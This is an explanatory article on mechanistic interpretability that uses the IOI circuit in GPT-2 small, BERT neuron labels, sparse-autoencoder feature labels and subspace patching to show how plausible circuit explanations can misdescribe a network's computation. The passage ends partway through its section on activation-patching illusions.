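# Why plausible circuit explanations of neural networks can be unfaithful to the model's computation

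## What a circuit explanation claims and when it is unfaithful

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. Training sets the network's parameters but leaves no account of what they do, so researchers try to reconstruct one, often as a *circuit explanation*. They identify a circuit, which is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that they claim produces a particular behaviour, and describe what each part computes. The explanation is *faithful* if it describes the computation the network actually performs.

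An unfaithful explanation can be easy to read, match the network's outputs and pass the usual tests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: taking the network apart, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing them. A mistake at any step can remain in the final explanation. How this happens depends on the details of the networks and the experiments, so those come first.

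### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Most of the examples below come from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use because it is small enough to analyze in detail.

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total at each token position is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and carries everything one layer passes to another. A component "reads" from the stream when it takes a linear projection of it and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output.

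An *attention head* moves information between positions. At each position it computes a weight for every token up to that point, takes a weighted mix of what the stream holds at those tokens, multiplies the mix by a fixed matrix and adds the product to the stream at the current position. Saying that a head "attends" to a token means only that the token's weight is high. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The heads' outputs add up, so an analyst can study or replace one head at a time.

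An *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron) works on a single position. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden activations, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by an output matrix, W_out, to return to the width of the stream. The hidden activations affect the rest of the network only through W_out. Because W_out maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, the hidden activations can change along at least 2,304 independent directions without changing the layer's output (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*).

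After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, so for two candidate words

P(Mary) / P(John) = e^(logit(Mary) − logit(John)).

The exponent is the *logit difference*. At a value of 3.5 the model gives "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John".

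In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to the alternatives. A component can add a fixed amount to the logit difference, whereas its effect on the probability depends on what the other components contribute. A component that raises the logits of both names equally also doesn't change the difference. But they point out that the measure is flawed because it rises both when an intervention makes the right answer more likely and when it only suppresses the wrong one.

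### Activation patching and ablation

Observing a component's activations reveals correlations. To learn what the component contributes, researchers change its activation and measure how the output changes. Their main tool is *activation patching*, also called interchange intervention, which they have applied most to *indirect object identification* (IOI). In this task, the model receives a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle to" and should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated 100,000 such sentences from templates. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of them, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

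A patching experiment on this task goes as follows.

1. Run the model on a source prompt, for instance the same sentence with "Mary gave a bottle to" at the end, where the right answer is "John". Save the activations.
2. Run the model on the destination prompt, the original sentence, and record the logit difference.
3. Run the destination prompt again, but overwrite one chosen activation with its saved value from the source run. Let everything after it recompute.
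4. Compare the two logit differences.

Wang and colleagues did this with four attention heads in layers 7 and 8, while the rest of the network still received a sentence in which John does the giving. The average logit difference between Mary and John was 3.55 before the patch, or odds of about 35 to 1 for Mary, and −3.16 after it, or odds of about 24 to 1 for John.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put such results on a common scale:

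patching effect = (LD_patched − LD_destination) / (LD_source − LD_destination).

An effect of zero means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of one means the model now behaves as it does on the source prompt. The source is an ordinary IOI sentence with the roles exchanged, so its logit difference for the same two names should average about −3.55. The effect is (−3.16 − 3.55) / (−3.55 − 3.55), or about 0.95. Four of the 144 heads therefore carry nearly all of the difference between the two sentences that affects the choice of name.

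Patching only detects components that handle the *difference* between the two prompts being compared. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that track the language and may miss those that deal with the landmark. A patching result also doesn't establish how the model behaves on prompts unlike those in the experiment.

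The result of a patch also depends on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda use *denoising* for inserting an activation from a run with the behaviour into a run without it, which tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* corrupts an activation in a run that has the behaviour, which tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. Suppose that component C responds only when A and B both do. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still not responding, but noising A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of A and B, denoising A restores the behaviour, but noising A alone doesn't break it.

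*Ablation* is similar to patching but cruder, because the analyst removes a component's contribution entirely. The analyst then has to replace it, usually in one of three ways.

Zero ablation replaces the output of the removed part with zeros. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the part's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

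Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant, a property that *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) also attributes to resampling. What "removing" a head means therefore depends on the reference set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar as the IOI sentences but with three unrelated names, because every IOI sentence repeats a name and averaging over IOI sentences would have preserved that fact.

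Resampling ablation replaces an activation with its value from another prompt and averages the effects of many such replacements. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes this from mean ablation, which inserts the average activation. Suppose an activation is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, and a later component squares it. Mean ablation inserts 0, so the later component outputs 0, while resampling inserts +1 or −1, so the output is always 1. A circuit's score can depend heavily on which replacement the researcher picks.

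### The circuit for indirect object identification

The running example is the IOI circuit, the most closely studied circuit in a language model. Wang and colleagues say it implements a short procedure: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. They attribute this procedure to 26 attention heads in seven classes.

In rough outline, the Duplicate Token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, with help from Previous Token heads, deliver much the same signal by another route. At the end of the sentence, the *S-Inhibition heads* (S for subject), which are the four heads in the patching example, read this signal and write to the stream which name is repeated. The *Name Mover heads* then read what the S-Inhibition heads wrote, attend to the other name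 and copy it to the output. Two Negative Name Mover heads make the right answer less likely, for reasons that are still speculative, and eight Backup Name Mover heads take over when the regular ones are missing.

The S-Inhibition heads identify the repeated name by both its position in the sentence and the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated the two with further patches and found that position matters more. Inverting only the position lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while inverting only the name lowered it to 1.77.

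They found most of this by working backwards from the logits with *path patching*, a variant of patching that sends a head's new value only to chosen targets and keeps the other heads' original outputs. Ordinary patching would have missed much of it. When Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time, swapping the repeated name and measuring the logit difference, they detected only one of the three Name Mover heads.

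Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for checking the circuit, and later work has relied on them, especially the first. Let M be the full model, and let F(C) be the average logit difference on IOI sentences when the circuit C runs alone, with every head outside it mean-ablated. C∖K is the circuit with the set of heads K also removed.

A circuit meets the *faithfulness* criterion if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The gap was 0.46 and F(M) was 3.56, so the circuit retains 87% of the model's performance. This definition of faithfulness is narrower than the one given at the start because it compares only outputs. We call a number of this kind a *faithfulness score*.

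*Completeness* requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit; that is, the circuit and the model should behave similarly when the analyst removes the same heads from both. This criterion is needed because models can have redundant mechanisms. If a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which suffices, a circuit with only one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score. But removing that mechanism from both leaves the circuit empty, while the model still works using the other one.

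Nobody can check every subset of 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and a greedy search for the worst case. The first two methods found small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit therefore fails this criterion, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

*Minimality* requires that for every head v in the circuit there is some set K, drawn from the rest of the circuit, for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. K is needed because removing one of several redundant heads can have little effect while the others remain. All the heads met this criterion, but the threshold was low enough to include a head that contributed about 1% of the original logit difference.

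Wang and colleagues also scored a naive circuit that had no Backup or Negative Name Mover heads. Its faithfulness score was 0.1, which they call comparable to the full circuit's, and only the completeness tests showed how much it left out.

### Same outputs, same components, same computation

A circuit explanation makes three claims, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

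The weakest claim is that the circuit gives the same outputs as the model. For IOI the evidence is strong. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran the published circuit on prompts held out from their scoring, with resampling in place of everything outside it, and its answers agreed with the full model's 99% of the time. (The 87% above concerns the size of the margin, and a smaller margin can still favour the same name.)

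A stronger claim is that the model uses the same components as the circuit to produce its output. The greedy search counts against this claim, and so does the finding that knocking out all the regular Name Mover heads reduces the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensate. The circuit also contains only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running, and when they knocked out every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The claim also covers the connections between components, since Geng and colleagues note that two circuits can have the same components but differ in which component feeds which.

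None of the three criteria tests whether the components perform the stated computation, which is the claim people care about. F depends on which heads are kept and on the final output. Swapping the descriptions of the Name Mover heads and the Duplicate Token heads in the write-up would leave all three results unchanged.

Evidence about the computation has to come from elsewhere, and Wang and colleagues collected some. The more a Name Mover head attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81). When the researchers simulated perfect attention to a name, the heads put it among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-Inhibition patch provides similar evidence. If those heads carry "John is the repeated name", replacing their output with "Mary is the repeated name" should make the model answer "John",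 and it does. Other parts of the account have less support. Wang and colleagues could not explain why the S-Inhibition heads attend where they do, and they did not investigate how the Induction heads produce a position signal, a different function from the one earlier work named them for.

An explanation can match a model's outputs on every input and still misdescribe its computation. For example, there are two ways to add 7 hours to 9 o'clock on a clock face. One can compute 16 and subtract 12, which gives 4. One can also start the hour hand at 12, turn it by 270 degrees and then by another 210, and see that it points to 4. The two methods agree on every possible pair of hours, so no test of outputs can distinguish them. But only the first method has a step where the number 16 appears, and changing that 16 to 17 would change the answer to 5. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer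 that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, which is closely related to turning the hand, whereas a person might have added the numbers by carrying.

If two algorithms agree on every input, an unmodified network behaves much the same whichever one it runs, though the difference matters to anyone who wants to edit the network. No one can test every input in language, so two algorithms that agree on every prompt in an experiment may still differ on others. In the IOI task, for example, "output the name that occurs only once" and "output the name that is not the subject of the last clause" both give "Mary" on every sentence of the standard form. If a sentence such as "Mary was in high spirits" is inserted in the middle, both names occur twice, and only the second rule still gives "Mary". Wang and colleagues tested this change, with a control in which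 the extra sentence mentioned John.

| Sentence | Name that occurs once | Name that is not the last subject | GPT-2 small: logit difference | GPT-2 small: prefers "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Mary | Mary | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| John mentioned again | Mary | Mary | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Mary mentioned again | no answer | Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

Neither rule describes the last row. A model that only looked for the unrepeated name would be guessing, and a model that tracked the subject would be unaffected by the change. The circuit explanation was useful for deciding where to look for failures, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without it. They also observed the S-Inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary". The standard sentences contain no second "Mary", and the explanation did not cover that case.

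### Where errors enter

Between a network and the published account of it, there are six places where things can go wrong:

- The label on a part. Researchers name a neuron or a head after the examples they looked at, and other examples would have suggested another name.
- The intervention. A patch or an ablation can put the network into a state that it never reaches by itself, or set off a mechanism that it does not normally use.
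- The simplification. A tidier stand-in for a component, or for the whole network, may agree with the original only on the inputs that someone tried.
- The search. Whoever or whatever looks for the relevant components can miss some of them, particularly where several do the same job.
- The score. A measure of matching outputs can rank a worse circuit above a better one.
- The choice among rivals. Several incompatible explanations may pass every test, and the one in print may just be the one that somebody found first.

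## Neuron labels that change with the dataset

Researchers usually name a neuron after its *top-activating examples*. They run the model on a large collection of text and read the ten or so passages that activate the neuron most strongly. If most of those are about chemistry, they label the neuron "chemistry". The same procedure works for any direction v in activation space. Researchers rank the passages by the dot product x · v, where x is the vector of activations for a passage. A neuron is the special case where v is 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else.

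A circuit explanation inherits any error in the labels of its parts, and faithfulness scores, which compare only outputs, don't catch it.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned that a neuron's strongest examples may not represent its ordinary behaviour, and that an accurate label doesn't establish that the network relies on the neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest, whom they cite, removed a well-known "sentiment neuron" from a language model and found that the model still detected sentiment about as well as before.

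### Three meanings for one neuron

The best-known case of misleading labels comes from BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran the standard BERT-base model on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other Wikipedia samples, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. BERT puts a special token at the start of every input, and the last layer's output at that token is commonly used to summarize the whole sentence. The study treats each of the 768 numbers in this output as a neuron.

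On the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, they opened with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Someone who used only one of these corpora would have found a clear label and had no reason to doubt it.

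To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated sets of ten sentences. Two annotators judged whether each set contained a pattern, which had to cover at least three sentences. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Sentences in the set | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators disagreed |
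|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns often changed with the corpus. On average, the annotators found about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

### Where the patterns come from

This is partly because the corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus with high accuracy from its 768 activation values alone. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus and can be about unrelated things.

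This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist at all. As a possible reason, Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The top ten sentences often lie close together, so they resemble one another whether or not the direction means anything. To test this, the researchers measured how closely the distances within a top ten matched the distances between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The average match was 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one, where 1 is a perfect match. The difference is statistically significant overall, but not within two of the four corpora. Both numbers are low, so it's hard to tell how far this closeness explains the patterns.

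Annotators also see patterns that aren't there. One of the six found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A *global concept* has a direction along which sentences about mathematics become more common, wherever in the space one starts.
- A *dataset-level concept* also has a direction, but it only works in the region that one corpus occupies.
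- A *local concept* is a cluster of sentences about mathematics, with no direction along which they become more common.

Someone reading ten sentences can't tell which of these they are looking at. To look for directions without relying on top-activating examples, the researchers sorted each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. By chance, a token's frequency would rise or fall steadily across all five groups in 2/5! of cases, or 1.7%. In each corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs showed a steady rise or fall. Only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora, but fewer than one such pair in ten million would be expected by chance. So BERT has some global directions, though most of the regularities hold in only some of the corpora. The tokens that most often changed steadily in all four were the quotation mark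 and words like "can" and "is", which an annotator looking for a topic would probably overlook.

### What the random directions imply

The result for random directions casts more doubt on neuron labels than the case of neuron 221 does. Nobody trained BERT to use a random mixture of 768 numbers, yet the annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets of ten top-activating sentences for such mixtures. If the top ten sentences for almost any direction have something in common, a pattern in a neuron's top ten is very little evidence that the network uses the neuron to represent that pattern.

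This evidence is limited, partly because these "neurons" are coordinates of the model's final output vector. The hidden activations of an MLP layer are more plausible as natural units, because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each of them separately. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at earlier layers only informally.

The sample is also small. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91% for the neurons and from 66% to 91% for the random directions, compared with 6% to 31% for the random sentences. This is enough to conclude that top-activating sentences look more meaningful than random ones, but not that neurons and random directions are equally meaningful. The counts for the four corpora add up to 25, with as few as five in one corpus, so the "25 neurons" seem to be 25 sets of sentences, and the average of 2.5 patterns probably rests on fewer than 25 neurons.

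The sets also overlap, so the annotators saw some of the same sentences several times. The most unusual 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of the top-ten places in that corpus, but the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most unusual 10%.

### Testing a written label

A label makes predictions, so researchers can test it on text that did not contribute to it. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone and correlating the predictions with the real activations. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, then took 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8 and measured two things:

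precision = share of the text matching the label that activates the neuron

recall = share of the text activating the neuron that matches the label.

Mean precision was 0.64 and mean recall was 0.50. In the test sentences, the neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. The explanations tested were among the top 0.6% by GPT-4's score, and within this sample the score was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (−0.1).

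Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a good score. The score for GPT-4's labels used ten passages, five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about 2001, but the score only drops if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label will almost always look perfect.

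Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons have the effects that their labels suggest. If a set of neurons represents years, and the model is completing "The year after 2023 is", then giving those neurons the values they had on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001". The *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such replacements that produce the predicted output. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations had about the same IIA as neurons chosen at random, though they did somewhat better on numbers.

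Huang and colleagues found no task where patching one neuron changed the behaviour, so testing only single neurons could be unfair to the labels. But they also patched sets of neurons, and IIA was far higher when they chose the sets by how well the neurons' activations tracked the relevant words than when they used the explanations. The same layers therefore contained useful neurons that selecting by explanation had missed.

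### Are newer features better?

The strongest reply is that neurons were the wrong things to label. Many researchers now use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a *feature*, and most features are zero on any given input. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one specific thing, unlike a neuron, which stands for several. Labelling features is also cheap. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) puts the cost of having a language model label and score 540 features at about $50.

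Decent evidence supports this reply. According to the review of earlier work in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), SAE features have received higher automated interpretability scores than neurons or random directions. BERT's neurons showed no such advantage over random directions. However, researchers have also found plausible feature labels in untrained networks. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that track whether a question is answerable and found some that kept working on unfamiliar datasets.

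Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared the features that activate on an English sentence with those that activate on its Russian paraphrase. On average, 39% of the features active on either sentence were active on both, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. Since the English and Russian texts share neither script nor vocabulary, some of the shared features probably track meaning.

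A feature can be more specific than its label. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the dataset, the label will be "Tom", and it will score perfectly when tested on the same dataset. In an informal check, about half of the features had almost perfect labels, and the other half had labels that were too broad to varying degrees.

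*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, labels as web development instructions. The feature responds to the programming language Dart, so text written from that label didn't activate it. The paper promotes a rival labelling method, so its example may not be typical. A label needs to pass two tests, because they catch different errors. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) notes that writing new text from a label penalizes labels that are too broad, while checking whether a label matches known examples penalizes those that are too narrow.

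#### Across datasets

The closest modern counterpart to the BERT study is by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, who had language models label and score SAE features from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They repeated this with text from four corpora and with different random draws of examples from the same corpus. To measure consistency they used the intraclass correlation,

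ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature),

where anything below 0.5 counts as poor. Across corpora it ranged from 0.02 to 0.41, depending on the model and the scoring method. Across random draws it was no higher than 0.35 and sometimes below zero.

On Pythia-160M, the mean score for one scoring method stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora, even though individual features changed rank. With three of the four scoring methods, the ten best-labelled features on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

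Some of the variation between corpora may be legitimate, since a feature for legal language would rarely activate on computer code. Van der Ben and colleagues reply that scores were also unstable between two corpora of general web text. They measured whether scores were consistent but did not establish whether the labels were right. Automated measurements of the labels' similarity stayed high throughout, so the labels may have changed much less than neuron 221's did, even though how well they appeared to fit changed.

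Karne tested the labels more directly with Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and can convert from one to the other without loss. He took features in Gemma-3-27B that activated on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose Neuronpedia labels described a topic. He then counted how often each failed to activate on the same content in another form. In the deepest layer he tested, the miss rate was 7.3% for an English paraphrase, 25.6% for Serbian in Latin letters and 34.6% in Cyrillic. A feature labeled "Olympic athletes", for example, failed to activate on a sentence about a Polish skier only when it was in Serbian Cyrillic.

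Selecting features that already worked in English and Russian inflates the gap between those languages and Serbian, as Karne acknowledges, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts. The labels were mostly accurate on the features' top-activating examples, so someone who checked only those examples would not have noticed a problem.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a similar failure in classifiers built from labelled features. Removing features whose labels seemed irrelevant helped on two datasets but didn't solve the general problem. At least one feature stopped tracking its concept on unfamiliar data.

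#### On weak activations

Labels come from a feature's strongest activations, but the feature may be only weakly active on the prompt that a circuit is supposed to explain. The evidence for this problem is less direct. The most stable scoring method in the study by van der Ben and colleagues compares top-activating passages with random ones, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the label fits passages with intermediate activations.

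*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines a common type of SAE that keeps the k largest feature activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. A feature just above the cutoff can drop to zero when someone rewords the input without changing its meaning. This happened mostly to rare features, including some that looked clear on their top examples.

SAE features therefore seem to avoid the worst labeling problem seen in BERT, where one neuron got three unrelated labels. Most of the remaining errors are labels that name roughly the right thing but are broader than what the feature responds to.

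### Labels in published circuits

Feature labels in circuits can also be too broad. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) re-examined labels that people had written for features in a circuit-tracing project. Several features had the label "plural nouns", though the annotators' notes restricted some to algebra and others to scientific text. A circuit diagram that shows only the short label omits those restrictions.

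Labels for attention heads have the same problem. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, ran its own experiments on the parts of a known circuit and described what each part did. The system seemed to do fairly well when they compared its descriptions with published analyses of six circuits, but some of the disagreements pointed to problems in the published labels. Earlier researchers had labeled one head in Pythia-160M's circuit for indirect object identification a "previous-token head". On 150 passages of ordinary text, the head gave its highest attention weight to the previous token only 42% of the time.

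That number alone doesn't show the label is wrong, because a circuit explanation for one task only has to be right about that task. But the pattern didn't appear consistently in the system's own experiments either, and those started from the task's prompts.

Agreement with published labels is also weak evidence that an automated labeller works, because the labeller may have memorised them. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for indirect object identification without giving it any data, it listed the heads by layer and number along with their functions. When Claude was given experimental results, it didn't rely on memory alone, since its descriptions got much worse after the researchers replaced most of the results with scrambled ones. Milder scrambling barely changed the descriptions, which could mean either that Claude had memorised the answers or that it could still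 interpret the noisy data.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped the weights of every pair of heads in five circuits and scored how well each grouping of heads fitted the results, on a scale from −1 to 1. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the published groupings between 0.02 and 0.21, so the published ones have some basis, though hardly any in one circuit. The test only checks which heads belong together, so a group with the wrong description would get the same score.

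## Patching a direction can activate a pathway the model does not use

Researchers can test whether a direction in activation space carries some piece of information by replacing the activation along that direction and checking whether the model's output changes as predicted. But Makelov and colleagues found that such a patch can change the output as predicted even though the unpatched model doesn't use that direction for the task. Researchers agree on most of the algebra but disagree about whether this is a flaw in the method or a discovery about networks.

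### How to patch one direction

Patching a whole component replaces all of its activations. *Subspace patching* replaces only the part that lies along chosen directions. For a single direction v, written as a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

h_patched = h_dest + (v · h_source − v · h_dest) v,

where h_source and h_dest are the component's activations on the source and destination prompts. The dot product v · h is the activation's value along v. The formula takes out the destination's value along v and puts in the source's, and it leaves everything perpendicular to v alone.

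Researchers patch directions because networks often seem to represent a piece of information as a combination of many neurons. Finding the right combination is hard. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for it by gradient descent. The researcher first writes down a hypothesised algorithm with named variables. For IOI, a variable could record whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause, and the next step could output the name in the other position. DAS then patches between pairs of prompts along a trial direction, repeatedly adjusting the direction to push the output towards the answer that the algorithm would give if the variable had its value from the source prompt. DAS does this by learning a rotation of the activation space, which is a narrower search than one over more flexible maps.

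The usual measure of success is again IIA, the share of patches with the predicted result. Both the training objective and IIA depend only on the model's final output, so neither shows how a patch had its effect, even when IIA is 100%.

### Two directions that do nothing alone

A patch along v can change the output only if the prompts differ along v, since otherwise the bracket in the formula is zero, and something later in the network depends on the activation along v. A direction that the model uses to carry the information meets both conditions. Makelov and colleagues noticed that a direction can also meet both by combining two unrelated directions, one along which the prompts differ and another that later parts of the network depend on.

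This is easiest to see in an MLP layer, whose hidden activations can change along many directions without changing the layer's output. These directions are the vectors n that satisfy W_out n = 0, and they form the *null space* of the output matrix W_out. The *row space* is the set of directions perpendicular to every vector in the null space. Every direction is the sum of a null-space part and a row-space part, and only the row-space part can affect the output.

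Let n be a unit vector in the null space of W_out along which the two prompts' activations differ. Makelov and colleagues call this direction *causally disconnected*. Let m be a unit vector perpendicular to n. Changing the activation along m would change the model's answer, but the two prompts have the same value along it. They call this direction *dormant*. Patching along either direction alone does nothing, because W_out n = 0 and the prompts do not differ along m.

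Now patch along their normalised sum, v = (n + m)/√2. Let Δ be the difference between the prompts along n, so Δ = n · h_source − n · h_dest. The prompts agree along m, so

v · h_source − v · h_dest = Δ/√2.

The patch adds this number times v, which is (Δ/2)(n + m), and the layer's output changes by

W_out (Δ/2)(n + m) = (Δ/2) W_out m.

The prompts differ along n, which can't affect the output, but the patch turns that difference into a change along m, which can. The model never makes this change by itself on these prompts.

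An equal mix also has the largest effect. If v = cos α · n + sin α · m, patching along v produces a change of Δ cos α sin α along m, which peaks at 45 degrees. A method that searches for the largest effect on the output, such as DAS, will therefore tend to choose such a mixture when it can't find a better direction.

### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden activations h = x · (1, 0, 1), and outputs (0, 2, 1) · h. Unit 1 copies x but has an output weight of 0, so it is disconnected. Unit 2 has an output weight of 2 but is always 0, so it is dormant. Unit 3 copies x and has an output weight of 1, so the network returns x.

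Suppose we patch from input 5, with hidden state (5, 0, 5), into input 1, with hidden state (1, 0, 1).

| Direction patched | Hidden state after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2, mixed equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, v is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The values along v are 5/√2 for the source and 1/√2 for the destination. The difference is 4/√2, and multiplying it by v gives (2, 2, 0). Adding that to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. Unit 2's weight of 2 cancels the factor of one half in the derivation.

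After this patch, unit 3 still has its old value of 1, and the other 4 in the output comes through unit 2, which is 0 for every input the network can receive. Someone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the mixed direction carries the input just as unit 3 does. The unusual hidden state alone doesn't discredit the patch, because no input produces (1, 0, 5) either, and many kinds of patch push activations outside their normal range.

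### Name position in GPT-2 small

In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and the Name Mover heads in later layers use it. Wang and colleagues found that the layer 8 MLP, which is between the two groups of heads, contributes little to the task, so Makelov and colleagues looked there for a misleading direction.

They trained DAS on several hundred pairs of sentences to find a single direction for name position in the MLP's hidden activations at the last token. They did the same for the residual stream after layer 8. They then tested both directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not in the training data.

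The test patches ran between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names in the opening clause. Suppose the destination sentence starts with "John and Mary" and the source with "Mary and John", and John is the giver in both. The source's signal is that the repeated name came second. Inserted into the destination, that signal should steer the Name Mover heads away from Mary, and the model should wrongly answer "John". Makelov and colleagues measured the

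fractional decrease = 1 − (logit difference after the patch / logit difference before it),

which is zero if nothing changes and above 100% if the model comes to prefer the wrong name.

| What they patched | Decrease in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
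| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the MLP direction cut the average logit difference in the test sentences, which was about 3.3, by 46.7%. That lowers the odds for the right name from about 27 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1. Yet patching the whole MLP, which inserts the source's value along every direction, including this one, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The cut also shrank to 13.5% when Makelov and colleagues patched only the row-space part of the direction, even though the null-space part can't affect the output.

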